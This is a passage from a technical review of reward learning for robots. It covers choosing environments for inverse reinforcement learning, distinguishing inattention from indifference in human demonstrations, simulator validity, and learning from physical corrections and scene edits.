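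The sum runs over the candidate rewards. V* is the highest long-run score any policy could get in T if R were the true reward, and V is the score π gets. For each environment, the learner finds the policy with the lowest regret. It then asks for demonstrations in the environment where this lowest regret is largest.

In the tray example, with hypotheses V and R equally likely, the short route has a penalty of 4 when the object the person minds is there, and the detour has a penalty of 2. With the vase on the rug, the detour is best under both hypotheses, so the regret is zero. With the vase gone, a robot that takes the detour loses 2 if the person minds only the vase, and a robot that takes the short route loses 2 if they mind the rug, so the expected loss is 1 for either route. A vase on the bare floor also gives a regret of 1, and an empty room gives zero. The regret rule and the volume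 rule therefore both select a room with one object removed and the other kept. After the person takes the short route in the room without the vase, V is 88% likely and the regret for that room falls to 0.24.

Unlike the volume rule, the regret rule ignores uncertainty that has no practical consequences. If two rewards lead to the same behaviour in all the available environments, the learner doesn't use demonstrations to tell them apart. Once the regret is zero in every available environment, the average of the remaining rewards leads to optimal behaviour in all of them. Skipping those demonstrations is only safe if the available environments include the kinds of scenes where the robot will later work. For example, if the learner never considers a vase on bare floor, it will find no regret in confusing the vase with the rug.

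The first test of the rule used a small maze with three goal squares and strips of lava. The simulated expert walked to the nearest goal it could reach and avoided the lava. The learner could add, move or remove obstacles, but couldn't change the goals or the lava. With two demonstrations in each maze, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava after three rounds. When it saw only one fixed maze, it found just the nearest goal. Randomly placed obstacles failed too, because the expert kept going to the same goal or had no way through. In another version of the maze, the learner still hadn't found all three goals after eight random layouts.

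For tests closer to robotics, the researchers used a continuous maze and four simulated bodies whose proportions and gravity they could vary. Each method received 50 demonstrations. The methods that used several environments drew them from a set of 20, and the others used only the original one. The researchers then trained new policies on the learned rewards and scored them in ten environments that were new to every method. In the table, 100 is the expert's score and 0 is the score of random actions. The last column gives the better score from two methods that copy the expert's behaviour in the original environment without learning a reusable reward.

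| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Random environments | One environment | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −6 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |
| Ant | −86 | −95 | −97 | 75 |

Choosing environments at random did slightly better than choosing them by regret on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and worse on the other three tasks. None of these gaps is much larger than one and a half standard errors, so the control tasks give only weak evidence for choosing by regret. They give better evidence that varying the environments helps, especially on Hopper, where random environments raised the score from 34 to 56.

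Imitation did much better than reward learning on Swimmer and Ant. The copied Swimmer movements kept working when gravity and body shape changed, so the robot did not need a learned reward. On Ant, all three reward-learning methods did worse than random actions. The researchers had found their inference method unstable in general, and no choice of environments can make up for that. A learned reward is most useful when the right behaviour changes with the scene, as when a person walks round a vase in one room and straight across the next.

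### Choosing by information

The regret rule was introduced without a guarantee about how many demonstrations it needs. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) proved such a guarantee for a different rule, which measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in an environment would respond to a small change in the reward weights. They call this the information the environment provides. If behaviour would not respond to a particular change, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal that change.

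For a choice between two routes at β = 1, the information about one feature's weight is p(1 − p) times the square of the difference in that feature between the routes, where p is the probability of taking the detour. When the vase stands on the rug, the room gives no information about how to divide the penalty between the vase and the rug. Without the vase, the room gives information about the rug's weight alone. This information is about 0.11 when p is 0.12 or 0.88. It is about 0.0025, some forty times less, for the very cautious person who still takes the detour 99.75% of the time after the vase has gone. Because p(1 − p) peaks at p = 0.5, a good test is one where the person might well take either route.

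Villin and colleagues' learner first visits each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add most to the information already collected. They proved that, with this method, the largest loss from using the learned reward in any available environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. After the initial visits, the rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are.

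In an environment outside the set, a further error can remain because no available environment reveals certain aspects of the reward. More demonstrations from the available environments don't reduce this error, just as more runs past a vase on a rug don't show which of the two the person is being careful about.

In simulated worlds with 20 states, the choice of environment made no difference when all the environments revealed the same things. When the environments differed by about equal amounts, the new rule visited them almost in rotation. The rule was most useful when some environments were near-duplicates and others were unusual. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The worst-case loss was 0.136 for their method, 0.165 for the regret rule, 0.196 for plain rotation and 0.244 for a single environment. In the evenly varied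 sets, the loss was slightly lower for rotation (0.032) than for the regret rule (0.033).

Skipping the initial tour gave the best results, although the proof does not cover that version. In a set of 100 random mazes, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as rotation did with 100.

### From changed dynamics to changed scenes

All these methods keep the reward of each state fixed and vary what actions lead to. With the vase gone, each step still leads to the same spot on the floor, but a spot that was risky to cross with a tray is now harmless. If the learner treats spots on the floor as states, the reward itself has changed, and the two-environment theorem no longer applies.

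Changing the walls also cannot replace changing the features when two features always occur together. In the lava maze, the learner could find out which squares the expert avoided, but not whether the reason was the lava's heat or its colour, since every lava square had both. Likewise, if a rug covers exactly the squares near the vase, no arrangement of the furniture can show which of the two the person is careful about. If the rug extends well beyond the vase, the experimenter could separate the two without touching the vase, by placing a cupboard so that the person must either cross a far corner of the rug or take a longer way round.

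The theory fits scene changes better when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weights stay the same across scenes. Tung and colleagues use this form in CRED, with features that depend on both the path and the environment. Removing the vase then changes the features of the short route, and the person's choice still narrows the possible weights. The volume and regret rules apply directly, because they need only a prediction of what the person would do in each scene under each candidate reward. The tray calculations used them this way. The search by halving does not apply, because it requires gambles.

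The learner could instead count the vase's presence as part of the state. However, Rolland and colleagues proved that if the state includes a variable that changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else, no number of environments can identify the reward, even up to a constant. In their example, an agent on a grid may prefer days with a west wind, but its actions can't show this because they don't affect the wind. Similarly, if other people decide where the vase stands and the person never touches it, the person's route can't show whether they like having it in the room. A robot that only carries trays doesn't need to know this, but one that also tidies up does, because it can put the vase away.

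Restricting the reward to a few known features can remove this obstacle. Rolland and colleagues tested a 400-state economic model of a firm's investment, in which the firm could not influence one variable, a productivity level. The matrix in their test had a rank of 552, but identifying the reward required a rank of 799, so the reward remained ambiguous. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the revised test showed that two environments determined it exactly. This improvement depends on choosing the right features. For example, if a person cares about a vase only when it stands on a rug, the features must include one for that combination.

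A learner can also act optimally in a new environment without fully identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues found that demonstrations under four different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for any other pattern, although the reward stayed ambiguous. They show that this is possible exactly when demonstrations in the new environment would not narrow down the possible rewards any further. For the tray, this suggests choosing scenes based on the combinations of vase and rug the robot is likely to meet.

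### What the theory assumes about the person

Amin and Singh's sets of possible rewards assume perfectly optimal behaviour, and each observation permanently rules out some rewards. Suppose the person's true penalty for crossing the rug is 4, but they cross it once through an oversight. The learner concludes that the penalty is at most 2, and no later demonstration can restore the true value. If the person lapses like this in 12% of runs, the probability of at least one lapse in ten demonstrations is about 72%.

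Methods based on the Boltzmann model tolerate lapses, but many of them need a value for how random the person is. Villin and colleagues showed that a wrong value adds an error that grows with the square of the mismatch, so a 20% mismatch can add four times as much error as a 10% one. An expert who is slightly mistaken about the task also adds an error, and collecting more demonstrations removes neither. The analysis also assumes that the person makes the same mistake everywhere, as if they had a slightly different reward. It doesn't cover someone who is attentive in a familiar room and distracted in a rearranged one, and the method depends on rearranging rooms. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not follow the idealised model.

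The theory also assumes that both the learner and the expert know the dynamics. The learner's knowledge can be imperfect, since Rolland and colleagues give a version of their rank test that allows for errors in estimated dynamics, and the control experiments needed only a simulator. The expert's knowledge is harder to guarantee. A simulated expert works out the best path through a new maze before its first step, whereas a person may follow their usual route until they reach the new wall. A learner that assumes the person knew about the wall will try to attribute the extra steps to a preference.

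In all the experiments with mazes and simulated bodies, the expert was a program that maximised a known reward. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats mazes with no way to a goal as useless, but Villin and colleagues' learner often chose such mazes and learned from them. When every goal was out of reach in an open layout, their expert wandered evenly, which showed that it valued all the squares it could reach equally. A person would probably stop and ask about the blocked route instead, so what the learner gained from these mazes may depend on the expert being a program.

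## What a change in a person's caution shows, and what no change shows

The programs that acted as the expert in these experiments detected every change to a maze and treated it as real, but people overlook changes, disbelieve them, and react to them for reasons that have little to do with what they want.

### Four explanations for unchanged behaviour

Suppose the person with the tray is crossing a bare floor by the short route. Someone puts a vase beside that route, and the person keeps to it. They may be indifferent to the vase, or they may have overlooked it. They may want to avoid it but find the detour too hard with a heavy tray. Or they may take it for a cheap prop, since few people would leave a valuable vase in a walkway.

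The table again uses penalties of 4 for passing the vase and 2 for the detour, with β = 1. The detour has a penalty of 6 for the person who struggles with the tray. The doubter thinks there is a one in ten chance that the vase is valuable, so the expected penalty for passing it is only 0.4.

| Person | Chance of a detour without the vase | Chance of a detour with the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Minds the vase and notices it | 12% | 88% |
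| Is indifferent to the vase | 12% | 12% |
| Minds the vase but overlooks it | 12% | 12% |
| Minds the vase but struggles with the detour | 0.2% | 12% |
| Minds valuable vases but doubts this one | 12% | 17% |

In a handful of runs, only a person who notices the vase, believes it is real and can easily walk round it would show a clear change in caution. A shorter detour would let someone who struggles to walk round it show their preference, and a more convincing vase would persuade someone who doubts it is real. Pointing out the vase would help someone who hasn't noticed it, but may also pressure someone who doesn't care about it to be careful.

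Teaching a robot by pushing its arm along a path can take considerable physical effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared workload ratings from 12 people who taught this way and 12 others who only answered comparison queries. The average score for physical demand was 31.7 for the demonstrations and 3.8 for the queries. These scores don't show that anyone failed to express a preference, but a frail person might well give up on a careful path that these participants could manage.

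### When inattention looks like indifference

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, their earlier paper, Merker and colleagues wrote the Boltzmann model with a separate attention weight for each feature as:

P(path | w, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(path))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and φᵢ(path) is the total of feature i along the path. Only the product of βᵢ and wᵢ affects behavior, so someone who gives the vase a weight of −4 and an attention of 0.01 behaves exactly like someone who gives it a weight of −0.04 and an attention of 1. More runs under the same conditions would measure the product more precisely but would not separate its two factors.

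However, inattention can look different from indifference. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who plan using a picture of the road that leaves out some objects. Ice carries no penalty of its own in the simulation, but it makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time, possibly into a parked car. Drivers with a bias towards ignoring ice crossed patches that a fully attentive driver would avoid.

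The researchers then fitted a standard reward learner, which assumes full attention, to 100 of these drives. It could explain the behaviour through random choices, impatience or a bonus for driving on ice. The real drivers had crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted policy crossed one and largely avoided the other, and it sometimes failed to reach the goal. The drivers had misjudged what would happen on the ice, and the learner could not reproduce that mistake by changing the rewards it assigned to them. So behaviour can reveal inattention to a feature that matters because of its consequences, at least if the rewards are already known, as Banerjee and colleagues assumed.

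They also found that a bias towards ignoring parked cars was harder to estimate than a bias towards ignoring ice or traffic cones. The simulated drivers lost 100 points for hitting a parked car, so they usually attended to parked cars whatever their bias. If people behave similarly, they will neglect minor side effects more often than disasters.

Varied conditions help a learner that allows for gaps in the demonstrator's understanding. In a simulation from *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), a demonstrator preferred a pink goal but reached it in only one of three demonstrations, because it did not understand the notches that gave access to it. A learner that inferred only rewards concluded with confidence that the demonstrator preferred the yellow goal. A learner that also inferred what the demonstrator understood got the preference right from the same demonstrations.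 *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) shows a limit of this approach. It assumes that attention takes effort, and from a person's choices in several environments it derives only a set of possibilities for what the person wants and how much effort attention takes.

### Finding the neglected feature and naming it

Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), looks for neglected features by how much they vary. Someone who carries a cup past a laptop at 39, 40 and 41 centimetres is probably controlling the distance. If the distances are 15, 35 and 60 centimetres, they probably aren't, either because they don't mind how close the cup gets or because they're concentrating on keeping it upright.

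How much variation is normal depends on the feature. The researchers therefore simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator attended to it and when they did not. The robot uses these records to assess each hypothesis H about which features the person neglected:

P(H | variances) ∝ P(H) Πᵢ P(varianceᵢ | H)

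P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the robot looks at the variances, and Πᵢ multiplies the probabilities for all the features. With four features there are 16 hypotheses, and the robot picks the most probable one.

High variance alone does not show whether a person neglected a feature or is indifferent to it, so the robot first discards features that are probably irrelevant. It asks a language model whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. The robot then avoids asking people about an apple on the table, but it also never asks about a bowl that has sentimental value only for its owner.

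The variance test also cannot detect spurious features. A person who cares only about a vase on a rug also keeps a steady distance from the rug, so the test would probably conclude that the person attends to both. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the variances as independent although features are often correlated. Finding out which of the two the person cares about still requires changing the scene.

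After the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations, the learner fits one set of reward weights to all the demonstrations but uses different attention weights for the original and new ones. It assumes the person paid little attention to the named feature in the original demonstrations and close attention to it in the new ones, and the reverse for the other features.

Merker and colleagues describe the request as a causal intervention. It acts on the person's attention and does not change the scene, so the new runs are not counterfactual demonstrations. An experimenter could combine the two methods by naming the vase before two runs, one with the vase and one without it.

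### ASQ in simulation and with twelve people

In the simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup across a cluttered table. It had to keep the cup upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and a person. A simulated demonstrator gave 10 initial demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five targeted demonstrations. ASQ needed fewer targeted demonstrations to recover the reward than choosing features at random did, and it came close to a version that was told which features the demonstrator had ignored. When the demonstrator ignored two features, ASQ's advantage depended on which two they were. When the ignored feature was height above the table, the learned reward was good from the start, because paths that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low.

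The simulated demonstrators followed the same attention model that the learner assumed, so these results show that the inference works if the model is right. To find out how people respond, the researchers asked 12 participants to guide a real robot arm by hand. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions. In one, the experimenter read out a request that named the feature. In another, the robot first showed the path it would take. In the third, participants received only a general request. The neglected feature was the distance to a person in one task and to a laptop in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations per task.

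The researchers added each participant's demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true reward across the test paths. With a named feature, the learned reward improved by an average of 0.021, or about 2% of the range. On average, it got slightly worse with the general request (−0.018) and after watching the robot (−0.016).

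Most of this advantage came from how the learner interpreted the demonstrations. The researchers applied the special attention weights only when the request named a feature. Without those weights, the change for the same demonstrations was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they applied the weights in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. They argued that the weights are justified only when the request names a feature, because otherwise nobody knows what the person was attending to.

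The participants' average distance from the named object hardly changed. In the laptop task, for example, the average distance score was 0.380 with the feature named and 0.378 with the general request. However, the participants differed from one another much more with the general request, and the standard deviation rose from 0.062 to 0.137. Some took the request as an invitation to show a safe working distance and moved closer to the laptop than before, while others kept as far away as they could.

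Participants also became less consistent about the features that the request did not name. In the task about the person, the spread in distance to the laptop was more than three times as large as with the general request. So naming one feature can lose information about how to balance it against the rest. In their follow-up work on comparison queries, Merker and colleagues found the same problem in simulation. When the initial demonstrations had neglected one feature, answers that considered only that feature helped at first, but after more queries the learned reward got worse.

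The study has two limits that matter for telling inattention from indifference. First, the request always named the feature that the initial demonstrations had neglected, so the study did not test what happens when the variance test picks the wrong feature. The researchers chose this design to measure the value of the request separately from the accuracy of the test. Second, they told every participant all four goals in advance so that everyone would care about the same features and only their attention would vary, so nobody was supposed to be indifferent to the laptop or the person. The study shows how naming a feature affects people who have a reason to care about it, but not whether naming it can identify people who have no such reason. The follow-up study, also with 12 participants, had the same limits.

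### Whether naming a feature creates the caution

Someone who hears that the robot is uncertain about the laptop may keep away from it only because the request suggests they should. Psychologists call it a demand effect when participants behave as they think the experimenter wants. In the ASQ study, participants had instructions to focus on what the robot did not understand, and most reported emphasising the named feature.

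The study's design partly answers this objection. The request could not have created the goal of avoiding the laptop, because the researchers had already given participants that goal. But the request could still have changed how far they stayed from the laptop, and the wide spread of distances suggests that it did. In a home, where nobody assigns goals, the request could produce the whole effect.

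Even without a spoken request, someone who watches an experimenter carry a vase into the room can guess what the test is about. It helps to make the change out of sight and to change an unrelated object, such as a lamp, before some of the other runs.

Naming a feature makes some evidence stronger and some weaker. Suppose that a person who minds the vase overlooks it half the time when nobody mentions it. Suppose also that an indifferent person who hears it named goes round it on half of their runs, to oblige. If the learner starts with no opinion either way, a single run gives these odds:

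| Request | If the person goes round | If the person walks past |
|---|---|---|
| Vase not named | 4.2 to 1 that they mind it | 1.8 to 1 that they don't |
| Vase named | 1.8 to 1 that they mind it | 4.2 to 1 that they don't |

It therefore makes sense to run the test first without mentioning the vase, and to mention it only if the person shows no caution. If they still walk past after hearing about it, indifference becomes much more likely.

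An experimenter could measure the demand effect by naming something the person has no reason to avoid, such as a fork on the table. If the person avoids the fork too, the request itself is producing the avoidance. Merker and colleagues did not include this check with people. In their simulation, they assumed that someone asked only about irrelevant features would repeat their earlier behaviour. For future work, they suggest a different safeguard: the robot asks whether a feature matters before it requests any demonstrations. The person could then say no, although some people might say yes to be agreeable.

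### Surprise and habit

A person may hesitate or swerve because a vase is new, not because they want to protect it. Repeating the run should help show which, since a lasting preference will remain after the surprise fades. But the first reaction can be weaker than a later one. In *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021) sent a one-metre-wide gym ball across the road in front of drivers at kilometre 6 and again at kilometre 12. The researchers expected a weaker reaction the second time, but the drivers braked harder, perhaps because the first ball had taught them what to watch for. An unprepared person can therefore show less caution than they would with a moment's warning, which also matters for the timing of takeovers.

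A new object can trigger a habit from elsewhere. For example, a warehouse worker may be used to stepping round anything on the floor. Swapping the vase for an unbreakable copy would reveal this habit, because the worker would step round the copy too. Habit can also hide a preference. Someone may have walked the short route so often that they set off along it before thinking about the vase. In that case, caution should appear or grow over repeated runs.

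### Caution in simulated danger

Disbelief is a particular concern when the danger is simulated, as it must be for hazards too dangerous to stage. Road-safety researchers have tested how closely behaviour in simulators matches behaviour around real vehicles. *Beyond Basics* explains the two standards they use. A simulator has absolute validity if, for instance, people's speeds are the same in it as on the road. It has relative validity if a factor such as alcohol changes their speeds in a similar way in both, even if the speeds differ.

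*Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments* (Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues, 2021) tested three groups of 30 people, one on a test track with real cars, one in a room with projected images and one with virtual-reality headsets. Two cars approached, and participants stepped forward if they thought the gap between the cars was long enough to cross. They accepted 47.5% of the gaps on the track, 45.0% in the projection room and 36.0% with headsets. Longer gaps made people much more willing to step forward in all three settings, and the estimated effect in each simulator was within about a fifth of the estimate for the track.

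The effect of the cars' speed is less clear. In all three settings, people tended to accept more gaps of the same duration when the cars were faster, perhaps because the cars were then further away. The effect was statistically significant only in the simulators. The estimate for the track was so uncertain that it was compatible with either no effect or one as large as in the simulators.

People took longer to step forward when the gap was longer, but only in the projection room. The room had no image on the floor, so a car disappeared while directly in front of the participant, which may have affected when people felt ready to start. A simulator can therefore make people appear to respond to a feature when they don't respond to it around real cars. Even on the track, participants took only one step forward and never crossed in front of a car.

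The bias a simulator introduces can also differ between studies. Feldstein and Dyszak (2020), in *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, also tested 30 people. According to Schneider and colleagues, participants wearing a headset considered crossing acceptable until a car was about 2 seconds away, but in reality only until it was about 2.8 seconds away. The headset made people look bolder in that study and more cautious in Schneider and colleagues' own. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people are slower to commit themselves in virtual reality. They would then accept fewer gaps when they have to step forward to accept one, but look bold when they have to step back to reject one, as in Feldstein and Dyszak's test.

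Gemonet and colleagues compared drivers' reactions to a ball in a real car and in a motion simulator, and presented the sessions as separate studies so that the ball would remain unexpected. Drivers slowed down for the ball in both vehicles, but they braked about 20% more often in the simulator. Their heart rate rose by about 5 beats a minute in the real car, a stress reaction that did not appear in the simulator. The ball made them turn the steering wheel further only in the real car. A learner that recorded only steering in the simulator could therefore have concluded that drivers didn't mind hitting the ball.

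A simulator can reproduce the pattern of drivers' behaviour even when their average speed is very different. *Evaluation of the effects of school zone signs and markings* reports an earlier check of a simulator in Beijing, in which speeds followed nearly the same pattern as on a real road (a correlation of 0.990) but averaged about 24 km/h higher.

Reviews disagree about how far to trust such results. *Simulator Validity*, an older review, concluded that driving in a simulator approximates driving on the road but does not exactly replicate it, and judged simulators valid for measures such as speed and when drivers start to brake. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* was less favourable. Across 44 direct comparisons with real driving, about half of the simulators achieved absolute or relative validity, and a third gave results that were not valid by either standard.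 More realistic simulators were not consistently more valid.

On this evidence, simulations reproduce the direction of an effect more often than its size, but not so reliably that the direction can go unchecked. The direction is mostly what we need to find out which feature a person is careful about, while we need the size to set the weight of a side-effect penalty. A simulated room could therefore help narrow down the features, and real crossings with a replica of the vase could then show how much the person minds.

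## Corrections: moving the robot or moving the object

A counterfactual demonstration requires the person to do the task again in a changed scene. With a correction, the robot does the task and the person changes only what they object to. They can push the robot or move the object they are worried about, and each kind of correction leaves different questions unanswered.

### What a push changes

Suppose a robot arm is about to carry a cup over a laptop, and the person pushes the arm aside. The push moves the arm further from the laptop, but as Ngui and colleagues point out, it also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these changes could have been the reason for the push.

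The most common controllers give way while someone pushes and then return to the planned path, so the robot learns nothing. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) compared such a robot with one that treats a push as evidence about the reward. Ten people corrected both robots on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it lower, and keeping it away from a laptop. They needed less force and less time to correct the robot that learned. They also rated how well each robot understood what they wanted on a seven-point scale, giving the learning robot an average of 5.1 and the other 1.7. But the learning robot had only one weight to learn in each task, so it could not attribute a push to the wrong feature.

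With several weights, it can. The robot feels the push at one moment and has to estimate the whole path the person had in mind. It does so by spreading the push smoothly along its planned path while keeping the start and end in place. It then compares the two paths and updates every weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α [φᵢ(corrected path) − φᵢ(planned path)]

As before, φᵢ(path) is the total of feature i along the path, here scaled so that the features are comparable. α (alpha) sets the step size. If the corrected path has more of a feature than the planned path, that feature's weight rises.

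### One feature at a time

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed a more cautious rule in 2018. It assumes that at any moment the person means to change only one feature, and it tries to work out which. The robot first calculates the change in every feature, Δφ. It then asks how well each feature i would explain those changes:

P(Δφ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · Δφ|)

Jᵢ describes how the features of the robot's best path would change if the weight of feature i changed. Calculating it takes too long during a push, so the robot assumes that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The most likely candidate is then the feature that changed most. The robot updates that feature's weight with the formula above and leaves the other weights unchanged.

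The table shows both rules at work on an invented push, with α = 0.5.

| Feature | Change caused by the push | Weight change, all at once | Weight change, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the laptop | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Closeness to the table edge | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Path length | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Tilt of the cup | +0.30 | +0.15 | 0 |

With the all-at-once rule, the robot also learns to favour long paths and a tilted cup, and the person has to undo this with further pushes. The one-feature rule avoids this here only because closeness to the laptop happened to change most. If the push had changed the tilt by 0.45, the robot would have learned only that the person likes a tilted cup.

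The rule therefore doesn't solve the problem of the vase on the rug. A push that takes the robot off the rug also takes it away from the vase, and the rule attributes the push to whichever feature changed more. Which feature changed more depends on the layout of the room and the scaling of the features, not on what the person cares about.

The one-feature rule helps when a person's pushes are clumsy. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their body. This person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps with the all-at-once rule and 3.56 with the one-feature rule. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two rules led to the same behaviour.

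They then tested both rules with 12 people and a real arm that carried a cup to a table. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, the one-feature rule led to a more accurate final reward. When only the height was wrong, the one-feature rule better preserved the cup's angle, which had been right from the start, but the height the robot learned was further from the target than with the all-at-once rule. Perhaps some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, in which case the one-feature rule would have ignored the change in height.

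In both tasks, the one-feature rule moved the weights in the wrong direction less often. Participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned, but they did not spend significantly less time or force on their corrections. They knew which features the robot used and had seen the path they were supposed to teach, so the study did not test people teaching their own preferences. *StROL* (2023) later tested a one-feature rule on tasks with three or four features. Some people spent a long time correcting the robot and still left it with a poor reward, and a newer method did better.

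People sometimes mean to correct two features at once. Someone who lowers a tilted cup while turning it upright wants both changes, but the rule registers only the larger one. Losey and colleagues' method partly allows for this by choosing a feature again at every time step, so the robot can learn about height first and angle afterwards from one long push.

A person may also need several pushes to express one wish. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two robot arms carry a bag of groceries towards a wet part of the table. The person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm away from the wet area squeezes the bag, so the person then has to adjust the other arm to relieve the pressure. A robot that considers the first push alone learns that the person wants the bag squeezed.

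Li and colleagues' robot therefore considers the whole sequence. For each candidate reward function, it adds up the rewards of the paths that the successive pushes produce and subtracts the person's effort. It compares the result with the best score that the same number of pushes could have achieved under that candidate. A candidate becomes more probable if the person's pushes come close to that score. In tests with people, the method worked better than treating each push separately or looking only at the final path.

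### Feature traces

All these methods need a list of features. If the list doesn't include distance to the laptop, the robot will attribute the push to something else. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, proposed FERL, a method in which the robot first checks whether its features can explain the push. If they cannot, it asks the person for feature traces.

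A feature trace is a movement of the robot from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights.

From these traces, a neural network learns to give every position a value φ between 0 and 1. If the arm passed through position s before position s′, the value at s should be higher. Training treats each such pair as a comparison:

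P(s has the higher value) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

This is the Boltzmann model with two options. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded order and encourages all the traces to have the same starting value and the same ending value. The average trace in the experiments had 39 positions, which gives 741 comparisons, so the method can learn from a few traces. The robot then adds the new feature to its list and returns to the original push to set the weight.

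With ten traces per feature, the network learned most of the six test features well, including closeness to a laptop. In three tasks with a real arm, FERL's rewards were more accurate than those from a method that learned from the same number of full demonstrations. A trace shows how the feature varies in places a good path would never visit, such as directly above the laptop. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to learning from demonstrations. The person teaches each feature separately, then shows how to combine them.

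Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people teach three features in a simulator. The features these people taught were much closer in accuracy to those the researchers had taught than to random ones. But the researchers told participants which features to teach. Someone who has just pushed a robot away may not know exactly what bothered them, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test this.

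A feature trace moves the robot, so it can be ambiguous in the same way as a push. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to train the network on both positions and orientations because of spurious correlations between the inputs, so they gave it only one or the other for each feature. The same difficulty arises with objects, since a trace that leads away from a laptop usually also leads away from the cup beside it.

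### Moving the object instead

Ngui and colleagues' method, FERRET, also accepts traces in which the person moves an object. The robot replays the same motion while the person edits the scene until they find the motion acceptable. Because the robot's speed, path length and posture stay the same, Ngui and colleagues conclude that only the moved object can explain the edit.

This rules out many explanations but sometimes leaves more than one. For example, if a cup stands beside the laptop, the person might slide the laptop away from both the cup and the robot's path.

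| Feature | Pushing the arm away from the laptop | Sliding the laptop away from the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from arm to laptop | Changes | Changes |
| Distance from arm to cup | Changes | Stays the same |
| Distance from arm to table edge | Changes | Stays the same |
| Path length and posture | Change | Stay the same |
| Distance from laptop to cup | Stays the same | Changes |
| Distance from laptop to table edge | Stays the same | Changes |

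The edit shows that the laptop matters, but the person may have been worried about the arm hitting it or about the cup spilling on it. The person could show which by sliding the laptop and cup in the same direction by the same amount, which keeps the distance between them the same.

The last two rows of the table also show why a person cannot express some preferences by moving the robot. Ngui and colleagues give the example of keeping a cup away from a laptop. If the arm touches neither object, the distance between them is the same whatever path the arm takes. The difference in the update formula is therefore zero, and the weight never changes. In the Boltzmann model, the feature adds the same amount to the reward of every path, so it cancels out of the probabilities. Scene edits are limited too, because a person cannot ask for a slower arm or a different posture by moving objects. Ngui and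 colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of correction as complementary.

To learn from scene edits, a model has to represent where objects are relative to the robot. FERL's network receives the robot's state and the objects' positions, and has to learn the relations between them. FERRET's relational model scores each object separately with the same small network, and the highest scores dominate the result. For each object, the network receives the gripper's position relative to the object, the distance to the object's centre and outline, the object's type, and attributes such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. It also receives the attributes of anything the robot is carrying. Because the positions are relative, moving the laptop 30 centimetres to the left changes the position and distance inputs in the same way as moving the gripper 30 centimetres to the right. The model can therefore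 learn the same feature from either kind of trace.

The graph model represents the scene as linked points for the gripper and for the centre and corners of each object. It passes information along the links, including those between objects, so it can represent an open cup standing next to a laptop. The graph model has to learn the relations, whereas the researchers chose them by hand for the relational model. They tested two versions of the graph model, one of which limits the influence of large or distant objects.

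### Tests of scene edits

In the simplest test, the robot had to learn to avoid a laptop. When the traces moved the robot, all the models learned the feature, although one of the graph models needed more data. When the traces moved the laptop, FERL's network learned to avoid only small areas directly over it. Both graph models learned to avoid a much wider area than they should have. Only the relational model learned much the same feature from both kinds of trace.

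In the test mentioned earlier, with a harmless cup beside the laptop, no model trained on robot traces singled out the laptop. When the researchers moved the laptop, these models still predicted aversion around the spot where the laptop and cup had been. With scene edits that moved the laptop away and left the cup behind, the relational model learned something close to the right feature. The graph models again marked too wide an area, and FERL's network did not connect the feature with the laptop at all.

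This is good evidence that moving one object can separate features that stay paired when only the robot moves. But the learner also has to represent the scene suitably, since FERL's network could not use the informative edits it received.

In the test with open and closed cups, described earlier, all the traces moved the robot, so none were scene edits. The paper's account of the results is ambiguous. It states that the relational model and both graph models learned "similar features for the open and closed conditions", which could mean that none of them distinguished the two cups. However, the graph models had almost no error with the closed cup, where the correct value is zero everywhere. If they gave the same values for both cups, they must have predicted almost no aversion with the open cup too.

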